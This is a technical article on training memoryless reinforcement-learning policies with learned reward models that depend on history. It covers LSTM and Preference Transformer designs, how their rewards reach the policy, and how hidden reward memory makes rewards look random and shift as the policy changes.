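# Policies Without Memory Trained on Learned Rewards That Depend on History

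## A reward model that remembers and a policy that does not

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the policy, learns how to act from a numerical score, the reward, that it receives as it acts. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward, so engineers collect human judgements of behaviour and train a second program, the reward model, to predict them. Some reward models score each step based partly on the steps before it, but the policy often chooses its actions from the present situation alone. It can then receive different rewards at two moments that it can't tell apart because its input is the same at both.

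### States, actions and returns

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step $t$, the agent receives the current state $s_t$, a description of its situation such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, and chooses an action $a_t$. It then receives a reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on $s_t$ and $a_t$. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory.

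The agent's aim is a high expected return, where the return is

$$G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t .$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 two steps away adds 0.81 to the return. The value of a state is a policy's expected return from that state, and the value of an action is the expected return if the policy takes that action first.

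The process has the Markov property when the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) notes that some fixed policy that assigns one action to each state then earns as much expected discounted reward as any policy that uses the history. This guarantee is the usual justification for writing a policy as $\pi(a \mid s)$, and it no longer applies when the reward depends on earlier history.

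### Learning the reward from people

The commonest way to learn a reward is to ask people for comparisons. A person watches two short clips of behaviour, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, ties that choice to a learned reward $\hat r$. In the form that Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) give in *Preference Transformer*, it reads

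$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t)\right)} .$$

Each sum runs over the steps of one clip. The probability depends only on the difference between the sums. Equal sums give each clip a probability of one half, and a difference of 1 gives the clip with the larger sum about 73 per cent. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

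Reward models can be trained on ratings in much the same way. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) uses one rating per trajectory and trains the reward model to minimize the squared error between that rating and the sum of its step-by-step rewards.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), most work in the field assumes that the reward behind people's judgements depends only on the current state and action. The formula above doesn't require this, because the sum needs only one number per step, and that number can come from a function that also takes every earlier step as input. In robotics, *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a shift towards reward models that take in whole sequences.

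### Why a judgement may depend on what came before

The oldest argument for a history-dependent, or non-Markovian, reward is based on tasks and assumes nothing about psychology. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove described a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it beforehand. A state that records the scene at the moment of delivery does not contain the request. In their experience, it is usually easy to find a state description that makes a robot's movements Markovian, but harder to find one that makes sensible rewards Markovian.

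Human judgments can also depend on history. Early and colleagues give the example of a gymnastics routine, which judges score as a chain of manoeuvres whose start and end conditions are hard to define in advance. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot to do two backflips in each jump, so the reward has to account for how many rotations the robot has already made. Choosing different reward values does not always remove this dependence. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) cites a 2021 proof by Abel and colleagues that no Markovian reward function can capture certain tasks.

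People also change as they watch, which two papers illustrate with examples rather than measurements. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, borrow from neuroscience the idea that shifting internal states shape a person's responses, and mention a reader whose opinion of a text goes back and forth from one part to the next. Early and colleagues imagine a household robot whose owner wants different things from day to day, depending on mood.

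MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) measured something close to it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They had online workers train a virtual dog to walk to a goal by the shortest route that avoided certain cells. The workers gave every step feedback from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). For two episodes the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third it took the passable route in every group, so all the participants were responding to the same first step from the same cell. The average feedback for that step was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after passable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. Individual scores varied widely, but the gap between the first group and the other two is statistically clear. However, the history that mattered lay in earlier episodes, so a reward model whose memory resets at the start of each episode,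 like those of Early and colleagues, could not represent it.

Memory also affects how people judge an experience. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 students hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in for the same 60 seconds and then for 30 more, while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 chose the longer one. Someone who simply added up the discomfort of each moment would have chosen the shorter one. The proposed explanation is the peak-end rule, by which people judge a past episode mostly by its most intense moment and its last one, and give its length little weight.

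It is less clear how far this carries over to people who judge clips of a robot. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, pooled 174 effect sizes and found a strong peak-end effect (a correlation of 0.581), but the average of all moments did about as well. That complicates applying the result to reward learning, because the Bradley-Terry formula already compares clips by their sum, which ranks two clips of equal length the same way as their average.

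Newer evidence is mixed. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, tested 32 students on a word-learning app and found that the peak-end score tracked their overall ratings much better than the average did (0.761 against 0.314). But *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites surveys from three countries in which the duration-weighted average best predicted how people rated a whole day, and endings mattered little. The order of tasks therefore seems a stronger reason to give a reward model a memory. If the coffee counts only after a request, a reward that cannot depend on the request is wrong regardless of how people rate their experiences.

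### The formal setting

Early and colleagues write a history-dependent reward with the help of a hidden state that accumulates over the trajectory. In slightly changed notation,

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t, m_{t+1}), \qquad m_{t+1} = \delta(m_t, s_t, a_t).$$

Here $m_t$ is the reward memory, which is what the reward model carries forward from earlier steps. It starts every episode at a fixed value $m_0$. At each step, the function $\delta$ updates the memory with the current state and action before $R$ computes the reward, so the reward at step $t$ uses $m_{t+1}$. In practice, $m$ may be the internal vector of an LSTM (a network that processes a sequence one step at a time) or the window of past steps that a transformer takes as input.

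Events in the environment change $m$, but $m$ never affects what the environment does next, unlike in the general case of partial observability, where hidden facts can also affect future states. The math is the same whether we think of $m$ as a fact about the world that the state leaves out, such as an open coffee order, or as something in the judge's head.

Even the peak-end rule fits this form. Let $d_t$ be the discomfort at step $t$, and let $D_t$ be the average of $d_t$ and the worst discomfort so far. Set the reward to $r_t = D_{t-1} - D_t$, with $D$ equal to 0 before the first step. Over an undiscounted episode, the rewards sum to minus the final $D$. The memory has to hold two numbers, the worst discomfort so far and the previous $D$. In the cold-water experiment, mean discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14 was 8.34 after the first minute of the long trial and then fell by 2.65. If the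 one-minute mark was the worst moment, $D$ falls from 8.34 to about 7.0, and the extra half-minute of pain receives a positive reward of about 1.3.

The policy has no such memory. A memoryless policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ chooses its action from the current state alone, using the same rule at every step. Bacchus and colleagues call this a stationary Markovian policy. A time-dependent policy also receives the step number, but nothing else about the past.

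Pairing a memoryless policy with a reward model that has memory is optional, and it tends to happen because the two parts come from different sources. Kim and colleagues, for instance, combined their transformer reward with an existing learning algorithm and kept that algorithm's Markovian policy and value functions. The 2023 survey also lists an exception, a system by Abramson and colleagues with memory in both the policy and the reward model.

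The known remedy is to add the memory to the state. The pair $(s_t, m_t)$ and the action $a_t$ determine $m_{t+1}$ and the reward. They also determine the probability distribution of the next pair, since the environment generates $s_{t+1}$ and $\delta$ computes $m_{t+1}$. Both parts of the Markov property therefore hold for this augmented state, so choosing a policy $\pi(a \mid s, m)$ is an ordinary decision problem, and the policy needs no other information about the past.

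Bacchus and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for such an augmented problem gives an optimal policy for the original one. *DeepDFA* (2026) describes the same remedy for reward machines, which are small automata that follow the trajectory and output rewards. The automaton's current state serves as $m$. Adding memory makes the state space larger, sometimes much larger. If the reward depends on whether some condition held exactly $n$ steps ago, the memory has to record whether it held at each of the last $n$ steps, which can mean $2^n$ versions of a single state.

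The mismatch occurs mainly in control and robotics. Language models mostly avoid it because the state in their training is usually the prompt plus every token so far, as in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), so the policy receives the same text as its reward model.

### The key-and-door junction

A small example shows the difficulty. An agent at a junction has two actions. The action "key" fetches a key and returns the agent to the junction, with no reward. The action "door" ends the episode and gives a reward of 1 if the agent has fetched the key and 0 otherwise. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each decision after the first.

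In the notation above, the environment has a single state before the episode ends, the junction $J$, and the reward memory is a single bit. The bit starts at $m_0 = 0$. Choosing "key" turns it to 1, where it stays, so a second trip for the key changes nothing. Choosing "door" leaves it as it is. The rewards are

$$R(J, \text{key}, m) = 0, \qquad R(J, \text{door}, m) = m .$$

A policy that receives the augmented state can easily solve the problem by choosing "key" when the bit is 0 and "door" when it is 1.

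Early and colleagues used a similar example with more space, the Key task. Their agent moves on a plane and has to enter one zone to collect a key before a second zone gives any reward, but the state holds only the agent's position. Position can sometimes substitute for memory on a plane, because after collecting the key the agent may pass through places it never visits beforehand. That can't happen at the junction, because the agent makes both decisions in the same place.

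The memoryless policy receives $J$ both on its first visit and when it comes back with the key, so it must choose "key" with the same probability $p$ at every visit. This probability describes the policy completely.

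## How recurrent and transformer reward models are connected to a policy

At the junction, one extra bit would let the policy choose correctly, and the reward model already computes that bit. The code that connects the two determines whether the policy receives it. That code can pass on the reward alone, the reward with the reward model's full memory, or the reward with a partial summary of that memory. Early and colleagues normally give the policy the memory of their recurrent reward model. Kim and colleagues give the policy only the reward that their transformer computes.

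### LSTM reward models

In an LSTM reward model, the reward memory $m_t$ is the network's internal vector, or hidden state. Early and colleagues limited it to two numbers, which was enough for their tasks and let them plot it. At each step, a small network extracts features from the state and action. The LSTM combines these features with $m_t$ to produce $m_{t+1}$, and a second small network, the head, turns the result into a number.

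In the oldest of the designs they compare, the head predicts the rating for the whole trajectory, and training uses only its output at the last step. To get step rewards after training, they apply the head at every step, as if the trajectory had ended there, and subtract the previous step's output from each output. The peak-end reward came from the same kind of subtraction. The step rewards add up to the predicted rating, but training doesn't directly constrain the intermediate outputs.

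In their own designs, the head outputs a reward for each step, and the predicted rating is the sum of these rewards, so training adjusts the step rewards directly. The best version also feeds the current features straight into the head, which leaves the hidden state free to record the past.

The difference is visible on the Key task, where the correct step rewards were known because the ratings came from a programmed reward function. The oldest design predicted the ratings best, with a mean squared error of 0.360 against 0.391 for the version with the direct connection. But its step rewards had an error of 0.010, hardly better than the 0.011 of a model with no memory, while the version with the direct connection had an error of 0.001. So a reward model can fit ratings of whole trajectories well and still be wrong about the individual step rewards, which the policy learns from.

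To train an agent, Early and colleagues put the finished reward model in a wrapper, a piece of code that sits between the agent and a simulator that gives no rewards of its own. One episode runs as follows:

1. The wrapper sets the memory to its starting value $m_0$.
2. The agent chooses $a_t$, and the LSTM computes $m_{t+1}$ from $m_t$, $s_t$ and $a_t$.
3. The head computes the reward $r_t$.
4. The simulator moves to $s_{t+1}$.
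5. The wrapper gives the agent the reward and its next observation, which is either $s_{t+1}$ alone or $s_{t+1}$ joined with $m_{t+1}$. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat until the episode ends.

Without the reset in the first step, the bit at the junction would keep its value from one episode to the next, and an agent that had fetched the key once could open the door for a reward of 1 in every later episode without fetching it again.

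The choice in the last step determines whether the policy has a memory. The learning algorithm is the same either way, because the memory only adds numbers to the agent's input. Early and colleagues used standard algorithms, Deep Q-Networks for the four navigation tasks and Soft Actor-Critic for a lunar lander.

An LSTM keeps a cell state as well as a hidden state, and its next hidden state depends on both. Early and colleagues describe passing the agent the hidden state, but for the augmented state to be exactly Markovian, the wrapper would have to pass the cell state too, since two histories can produce the same hidden state with different cell states.

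They withheld the memory only in a control condition where the agent received the true reward, so they never paired a learned LSTM reward with a memoryless policy. Kim and colleagues later ran that combination as a baseline. They rebuilt the LSTM with the direct connection, fitted it to comparisons of clips instead of ratings, and gave the policy its rewards but not its hidden state.

### The Preference Transformer

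A transformer takes in a whole sequence at once and uses attention layers to mix information between positions, rather than updating a vector from step to step. The Preference Transformer uses two kinds of attention layer to process a clip of $H = 100$ steps, or three seconds of video.

The model first turns each state and each action into a vector of 256 numbers and adds a learned code for its position in the clip. The causal layers then combine these vectors so that their output at step $t$, written $x_t$, depends only on steps 1 to $t$. Most of the experiments use just one causal layer.

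Next comes the preference attention layer, which computes three things from each $x_t$: a single number $\hat r_t$, which is the reward for that step, and two vectors, a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$. It compares the query of every step with the key of every step, later ones included, and turns the results into an importance weight for each step:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{\exp\langle q_i, k_t\rangle}{\sum_{j=1}^{H} \exp\langle q_i, k_j\rangle} .$$

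Here $\langle q_i, k_t\rangle$ is the inner product of the two vectors, which is large when they point in the same direction. The fraction is the share of attention that step $i$ gives to step $t$, and $w_t$ averages that share over all steps. Unlike the reward $\hat r_t$, which depends only on the past, the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip.

The score of a clip is the weighted sum of its rewards, and this score takes the place of the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula:

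$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t w^1_t \hat r^1_t\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t w^1_t \hat r^1_t\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t w^0_t \hat r^0_t\right)} .$$

Kim and colleagues point out that this reduces to the ordinary formula if every weight is 1 and the reward ignores the history. Their attention layer can't produce those weights, because the weights in a clip always add up to 1. The closest it can get is a weight of 1/100 for every step, which scores a clip by its mean reward instead of its total reward.

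The weights and rewards seem to capture different information. Kim and colleagues plotted both for the ant, a simulated four-legged robot, in a maze. The reward rose as the ant approached the goal and was low when it got stuck in a corner and flipped over. The weights spiked at particular moments, such as when the ant turned towards the goal or flipped over.

### From judged clips to rewards for a policy

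To train a policy, Kim and colleagues feed the model each step of a longer episode together with the 99 steps before it, and use $\hat r_t$ for that step as the reward. They no longer use the clip score or the weights, and they mention using the weights in reinforcement learning only as a direction for future work.

The weights are hard to keep in practice because a step in the middle of a long episode belongs to 100 different clips of 100 steps each and may have a different weight in each. Most of those weights also depend on what happens after the step.

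But without the weights, the agent can rank behaviour differently from the model fitted to the judgements. In an invented example with two three-step clips, clip A has rewards of 1, 1 and 1, with equal weights, so its score is 1. Clip B has rewards of 0, 0 and 2, with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so its score is 1.6. The fitted model gives B a probability of about 65 per cent of being preferred. The plain sums are 3 for A and 2 for B, so an agent that adds up the rewards does better with A. How often this happens in practice depends on how uneven the weights are, and the spikes in the ant's maze suggest they can be quite uneven.

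The agent also discounts later rewards, whereas the formula used to fit the reward model has no discount. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 99 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

The positions that supply the rewards also differ between fitting and use. During fitting, the model produces a reward at each of the 100 positions in a clip, using one step of history at the first position and 100 at the last. During use, every reward from the hundredth step of an episode onwards comes from the last position, an output that fitting trained only as one term among 100.

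The window also puts a hard limit on the reward memory. With a 100-step window, $m_t$ is the list of the last 99 state-action pairs, and $\delta$ adds the newest pair and deletes the oldest. In Early and colleagues' lunar lander task, the lander has to spend 50 steps on the landing pad, then take off and hover until step 500. After 100 steps in the air, the window no longer includes the landing, so the reward model can't distinguish a lander that has earned the hovering reward from one that never touched the pad. An LSTM can in principle keep the count of steps on the pad until the end of the episode.

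A longer window would not be enough by itself either, because the people who compared the clips saw only three seconds at a time, and their choices could not reflect anything earlier. The length of the window is also a design choice. SMARTlab-Purdue's *PrefMMT* (2024), a later transformer reward model whose code builds on the Preference Transformer's, has separate settings for the length of the judged clips and the length of the window it uses to predict rewards.

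The first 99 steps of an episode have fewer than 99 steps before them, too few to fill the model's input. Kim and colleagues' paper does not specify how to treat these steps. One option is to give the model a shorter sequence, which resembles the early part of a clip. Another is to fill the gap with blank entries and mask them out, but the result may then depend on which position codes the real steps receive. At the junction, a sensible episode lasts only two decisions, so this would affect every reward in it.

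Kim and colleagues drew their clips at random from longer recordings, so most clips presumably start partway through an episode. If a clip of the junction begins with "door", the agent may or may not have fetched the key before the clip began. A model fitted to such clips cannot distinguish these cases, so it may give "door" a reward between 0 and 1 even at the true start of an episode. Early and colleagues avoid this by fitting their models to whole trajectories from the first step, with the same reset that the wrapper uses later.

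Finally, Kim and colleagues rescale the rewards to make the training of the policy more stable. Their paper gives the formula

$$\tilde r_t = T_{\max} \, \frac{\hat r_t - G_{\max}}{G_{\max} - G_{\min}} ,$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the maximum episode length and $G_{\max}$ and $G_{\min}$ are the returns of the best and worst trajectories in the data. The multiplication makes sense, as it stretches the gap between those two returns to $T_{\max}$. The subtraction is odd, because it takes the return of an entire trajectory away from the reward of a single step. With $T_{\max} = 1000$ and returns of 300 and 100, a reward of 0.3 would become −1498.5. If an episode can end early, a penalty of that size at every step would make it attractive to end as soon as possible. The numerator may simply be a misprint.

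The zero point needs attention because comparisons don't determine it. Adding 5 to every $\hat r_t$ raises the scores of both clips by 5 and leaves the predicted choice unchanged. Seemingly minor details of a reward model can greatly affect the policy. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that performance on some simulated locomotion tasks dropped severely when its Markovian reward model lacked a particular activation function.

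### Relabelling a log

Most of Kim and colleagues' experiments use offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns only from a fixed log of past behaviour. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual approach as two phases. Engineers first fit a reward model to human comparisons and use it to add rewards to a log that has none. They then run an ordinary offline algorithm on the log with its added rewards.

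Adding rewards to logged episodes is called relabelling. When the reward depends on history, the program has to go through each episode in order. At each step it assembles the window (or updates the hidden state, for an LSTM), runs the reward model, and stores the output as the reward for that step. A window must not extend into the previous episode, or the first rewards of one episode would depend on the end of another.

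Once every step has its reward, the order of the steps no longer matters to the learning algorithm. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024), which builds on the Preference Transformer code, shows this in its pseudocode. It labels all the transitions first, then draws random batches of them to train the policy. The training uses Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), the offline algorithm whose Markovian policy and value functions Kim and colleagues kept.

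What the algorithm draws is a stored transition, which *DPR* (2025) writes in the usual way as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. After relabelling, it is

$$(s_t,\; a_t,\; \tilde r_t,\; s_{t+1}),$$

usually with a flag that marks the end of an episode. The reward $\tilde r_t$ may depend on 100 steps, but only the last of them is in the tuple. The other 99 are missing, and so are the memory $m_t$, the updated memory $m_{t+1}$, the step number and the importance weight.

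Two episodes at the junction make the omission concrete. In the first, the agent chooses "door" immediately. In the second, it fetches the key and then chooses "door". Leaving out the rescaling, a correct reward model turns them into three transitions:

- $(J, \text{door}, 0, \text{end})$
- $(J, \text{key}, 0, J)$
- $(J, \text{door}, 1, \text{end})$

The first and third agree in everything except the reward, and neither contains anything that explains the difference.

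This loss is avoidable because the information is still in the original log. The relabelling program could store $(s_t, m_t, a_t, \tilde r_t, s_{t+1}, m_{t+1})$ instead. It would need both $m_t$ and $m_{t+1}$ because the algorithm has to estimate the value of the situation before and after the action.

Relabelling also occurs while an agent is still gathering experience. To teach the simulated hopper its double backflip, Kim and colleagues collected 100 human comparisons every 10,000 steps, refitted the Preference Transformer, and relabelled the agent's stored experience with the new version. The hopper learned the backflip in three rounds. If the stored transitions had included an LSTM's hidden state, they would have had to recompute that each round too, since a refitted model may produce a different hidden state for the same history.

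### Three interfaces

The designs differ in what the policy receives when it chooses an action:

| Interface | Input to the policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | $s_t$ | Preference Transformer with standard IQL, Kim and colleagues |
| Reward plus memory | $s_t$ and $m_t$ | LSTM wrapper, Early and colleagues |
| Reward plus partial summary | $s_t$ and $\hat r_{t-1}$ | Additional experiment, Kim and colleagues |

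In all three cases, the policy learns from the reward during training, but afterwards its actions can depend only on the inputs in the middle column. Those inputs must be available whenever the policy is in use, so a policy with the second interface needs the memory part of the reward model to keep running alongside it.

Passing the reward model's full memory to the policy adds far fewer inputs for a small LSTM than for a transformer. With an LSTM, Early and colleagues added two numbers to the lander's eight-number state. A transformer with a 100-step window would add 990, because each of the 99 earlier steps has eight state numbers and two action numbers. This may be part of the reason people who use transformer rewards tend to leave the memory out, although a recurrent policy could build its own summary of the history instead.

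Kim and colleagues tried a much smaller addition, giving IQL's policy and value functions the previous step's predicted reward as an extra input. Scores went down overall, which they attribute to IQL settings tuned for Markovian inputs. It is also unclear how much the extra input could have helped, since the previous reward is informative only if the relevant event changed it. Fetching the key gives a reward of 0, so if the input also starts at 0, the policy receives $J$ and 0 on both visits to the junction.

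The step number would be a better summary there, since a policy could choose "key" at the first step and "door" at the second. It would also be enough for two of Early and colleagues' navigation tasks, in which the reward depends only on position and time. In one, a treasure zone switches from a penalty to a reward after 50 steps, and in the other, the zone moves back and forth on a fixed schedule. The step number is less reliable in the Key task because random noise disturbs the agent's movements, so it reaches the key at different times in different episodes.

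## Why the reward looks random to the policy and shifts as the policy changes

*Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) uses the term "reward conflict" for two stored transitions that differ only in their reward, like the two "door" transitions at the junction. An algorithm that learns from the current state alone cannot resolve the conflict, so it averages the two rewards. The average depends on how often the agent has the key when it opens the door, which depends on the policy.

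### The averaged reward

The updated memory $m_{t+1}$ depends only on $m_t$, $s_t$ and $a_t$, so the reward is also a function of those three. We write it as $R(s,a,m)$, where $m$ now stands for the memory just before the step. This makes no difference at the junction, because "door" leaves the bit unchanged.

Suppose an agent follows a memoryless policy $\pi$ for many episodes. Let $N_\pi(s,m)$ be the expected number of steps per episode that the agent spends in state $s$ with memory $m$. Among all its steps in $s$, the share with memory $m$ is

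$$d_\pi(m \mid s) = \frac{N_\pi(s,m)}{\sum_{m'} N_\pi(s,m')} .$$

Since $\pi$ chooses its action without access to $m$, this share is the same whichever action it takes. The mean reward for action $a$ in state $s$, or averaged reward, is therefore

$$\bar r_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R(s,a,m) \mid s,a\right] = \sum_m d_\pi(m \mid s)\, R(s,a,m) .$$

$R$ is the same for every policy, but the weights $d_\pi$ are not.

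At the junction, every episode includes one visit without the key. The agent comes back with the key with probability $p$, comes back again with probability $p^2$, and so on, which makes $p/(1-p)$ expected visits with the key out of $1/(1-p)$ in total. The share with the key is $p$, so

$$\bar r_p(J,\text{door}) = p, \qquad \bar r_p(J,\text{key}) = 0 .$$

A direct count gives the same answer. Each episode contains exactly one "door". The agent chooses it on the first visit with probability $1-p$, and otherwise it pays. This count weights every step equally, as most algorithms do when they draw stored transitions. Some theory discounts later visits, which would make the answer $0.9p$.

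Standard value learning uses this average. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) presents a convergence theorem for Q-learning, which estimates the values of actions, when its input leaves out part of the true state. If the agent's behaviour stays fixed and it keeps trying every action, the estimates converge to the solution of a substitute decision problem. The reward in that problem is the mean over the hidden states, which is $\bar r_\pi$ if the true state is $(s,m)$ and the input is $s$. In general the transition probabilities are averages too, but here the memory never affects the environment, so they are correct. Only the reward is distorted, which is enough to make the value estimates wrong.

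### The variance that memory creates

The law of total variance splits the variance of a reward into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}_\pi(r \mid s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid s,a,m) \mid s,a\right] + \mathrm{Var}_\pi\left(\mathbb{E}[r \mid s,a,m] \mid s,a\right) .$$

The first part is the randomness that would remain if the learner knew the memory. The second measures how much the expected reward differs from one memory to another. A trained reward model normally gives the same output every time for the same history, so the first part is zero and the whole variance is

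$$\sum_m d_\pi(m \mid s)\left(R(s,a,m) - \bar r_\pi(s,a)\right)^2 .$$

This spread is positive whenever the policy reaches $s$ with at least two memories that give different rewards for $a$. The reward can therefore look random to the learner even when the history completely determines it. The size of the spread in a real reward model has to be measured.

Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) use the same split for predictions of the next state in *STORI*, a benchmark of modified Atari games. They call the second part an artifact of perception because it comes from what the agent can't observe and would be zero if the agent observed everything.

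At the junction, the reward for "door" behaves like a random variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. With $p = 0.76$, the mean is 0.76 and the variance is 0.18. With $p = 0.1$, the mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.09. The variance is smaller at $p = 0.1$ because nearly all the rewards are 0, so it doesn't indicate a better policy.

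### Noise has a mean that stays put

Ordinary noise also gives a reward positive variance, and reinforcement learning copes with it well. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) uses a game in which an agent has to pick up equipment, mine gold or platinum, and carry the ore to a market. The payment varies with the purity of the ore and with market prices, which the agent can't influence. It also depends on history, because the agent earns nothing if it didn't pick up the equipment first. An agent that observes only its position would receive payments that vary for both reasons.

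Corazza and colleagues handle the noisy prices and the hidden equipment separately. Their reward machine tracks the equipment and the ore, and draws each reward from a distribution that depends on the machine's state. Q-learning that also receives this state can still find the optimal policy. They also prove that two machines with the same expected rewards lead to the same optimal policy, so replacing the noisy prices with their mean would not change the optimal policy. No similar replacement works when the policy can't see whether the agent has the equipment, because the mean then depends on how often the agent picks it up.

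At a hypothetical second junction, the key is useless and "door" pays 1 with a fixed probability of 0.76. While $p = 0.76$, the rewards for "door" at the two junctions have the same distribution, so a learner that looks only at those rewards can't tell the junctions apart. If the policy changes to $p = 0.1$, the second door still pays 0.76 on average, but the original door now pays 0.1 on average. At the second door, deviations from the mean reward are unrelated to anything the agent did. At the original door with $p = 0.76$, the deviation is +0.24 whenever the agent has fetched the key and −0.76 whenever it hasn't.

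Each policy update therefore changes the reward function the algorithm is learning, even though the environment and the reward model stay the same. The change can also work against the update that caused it. Averaged rewards of 0.76 for "door" and 0 for "key" favor "door", but a policy that chooses "door" more often has the key less often, which lowers the average reward for "door".

Many algorithms store transitions from earlier versions of the policy and average over all of them, which makes this harder to track. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the effect for rewards that arrive at the end of an interval and depend on everything in it. Each action's average includes more histories from the old policies that were more likely to take that action, so different actions are averaged over different mixtures of histories.

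Suppose the store holds equal numbers of junction episodes from $p = 0.76$ and $p = 0.1$. The agent already has the key at 43 per cent of the "door" steps but at 74 per cent of the "key" steps. The average reward for "door" is 0.43, which is wrong for both policies. A fixed log has the same problem, because its averages depend on the policies that produced it.

Sinha and Mahajan present a theorem showing that expected values can converge under non-Markovian rewards if the agent's behaviour stays fixed. Hyde and Santos's claim that such rewards leave expected values with no stable solution is therefore too strong for that case. But Sinha and Mahajan stress that the limit depends on the agent's behaviour, unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process. The theorem doesn't cover most algorithms, because they act with some version of the policy they are improving. The survey *Reinforcement Learning*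 describes the same difficulty for hidden states in general. Computing the best policy from statistics gathered under an earlier one gives a new policy, which produces different statistics.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a closely related problem, in which deploying a policy changes the environment's actual rewards and transitions. It proves that repeated retraining, with some regularization, converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly enough. A policy is stable if retraining under the conditions it creates would produce the same policy. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), such a policy is suboptimal.

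The junction is an extreme case of this when $p = 0$. The agent never has the key, so the door never gives a reward. Both actions then have an averaged reward of 0, and retraining provides no signal for changing the policy. The comparison is imperfect, though, because $R$ itself never changes at the junction.

### Larger networks, more samples and distributional critics

A network gives one output for one input. If it predicts a reward of $f$ for "door", its expected squared error is

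$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2 .$$

A larger network can reduce only the second term. At $p = 0.76$, the best prediction is 0.76. Its expected squared error is 0.18, and every actual reward differs from that prediction by either 0.24 or 0.76.

Barsainyan and colleagues distinguish between information that is missing from the input and information that is present but hard to extract, as it can be on a game screen. Better feature extraction helps when the information is present. When a variable is missing, increasing the network's capacity doesn't remove the ambiguity, and the agent has to keep track of history.

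More samples only make the estimate of the mean more precise. After 10,000 episodes at $p = 0.76$, the standard error of the mean is about 0.004, but the next reward is as hard to predict as at the start. The learner has got rid of its epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data, and is left with aleatoric uncertainty, which more data of the same kind doesn't reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that this division depends on the chosen inputs. In its example, two classes that overlap on one feature become separable once the learner has a second feature. The bit would be that second feature at the junction.

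When $p = 0$, the policy's rewards don't vary, but running it for more episodes would never show that "door" can earn a reward. A single episode that starts with "key" and then "door" would show it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) puts this kind of uncertainty in its own category, because the only way to remove it is to change where the data comes from.

A distributional critic estimates the whole distribution of the return instead of just its mean. For "door" at $p = 0.76$ it would learn a 24 per cent chance of 0 and a 76 per cent chance of 1. This describes the return more accurately than the single number 0.76, but it still doesn't show which case the agent is in, and it goes out of date when $p$ changes.

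*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) reports a similar effect in the Atari game Pong, where the exact timing of a reward depends on internal registers that the agent can't observe. Over five consecutive frames, the predicted distribution had two peaks, one for the case where the reward was still to come. Even after the reward arrived, the agent could not drop that prediction, because its state did not include past rewards.

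Bellemare and colleagues still give a reason to use such a critic, arguing that when hidden state makes outcomes look random, modelling their distribution gives the learner a more stable target. Their agent's median score across 57 Atari games was 178 per cent of the human baseline, against 79 per cent for a standard Deep Q-Network. Hidden state is only one of several possible reasons they list for the gain. The agent also still chose actions by their expected return, so at the junction it would use the same mean of $p$.

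### When the spread vanishes

The spread for a state and action is zero if the reward is the same for every memory that occurs when the policy reaches that state. For example, "key" at the junction gives a reward of 0 whatever the bit is.

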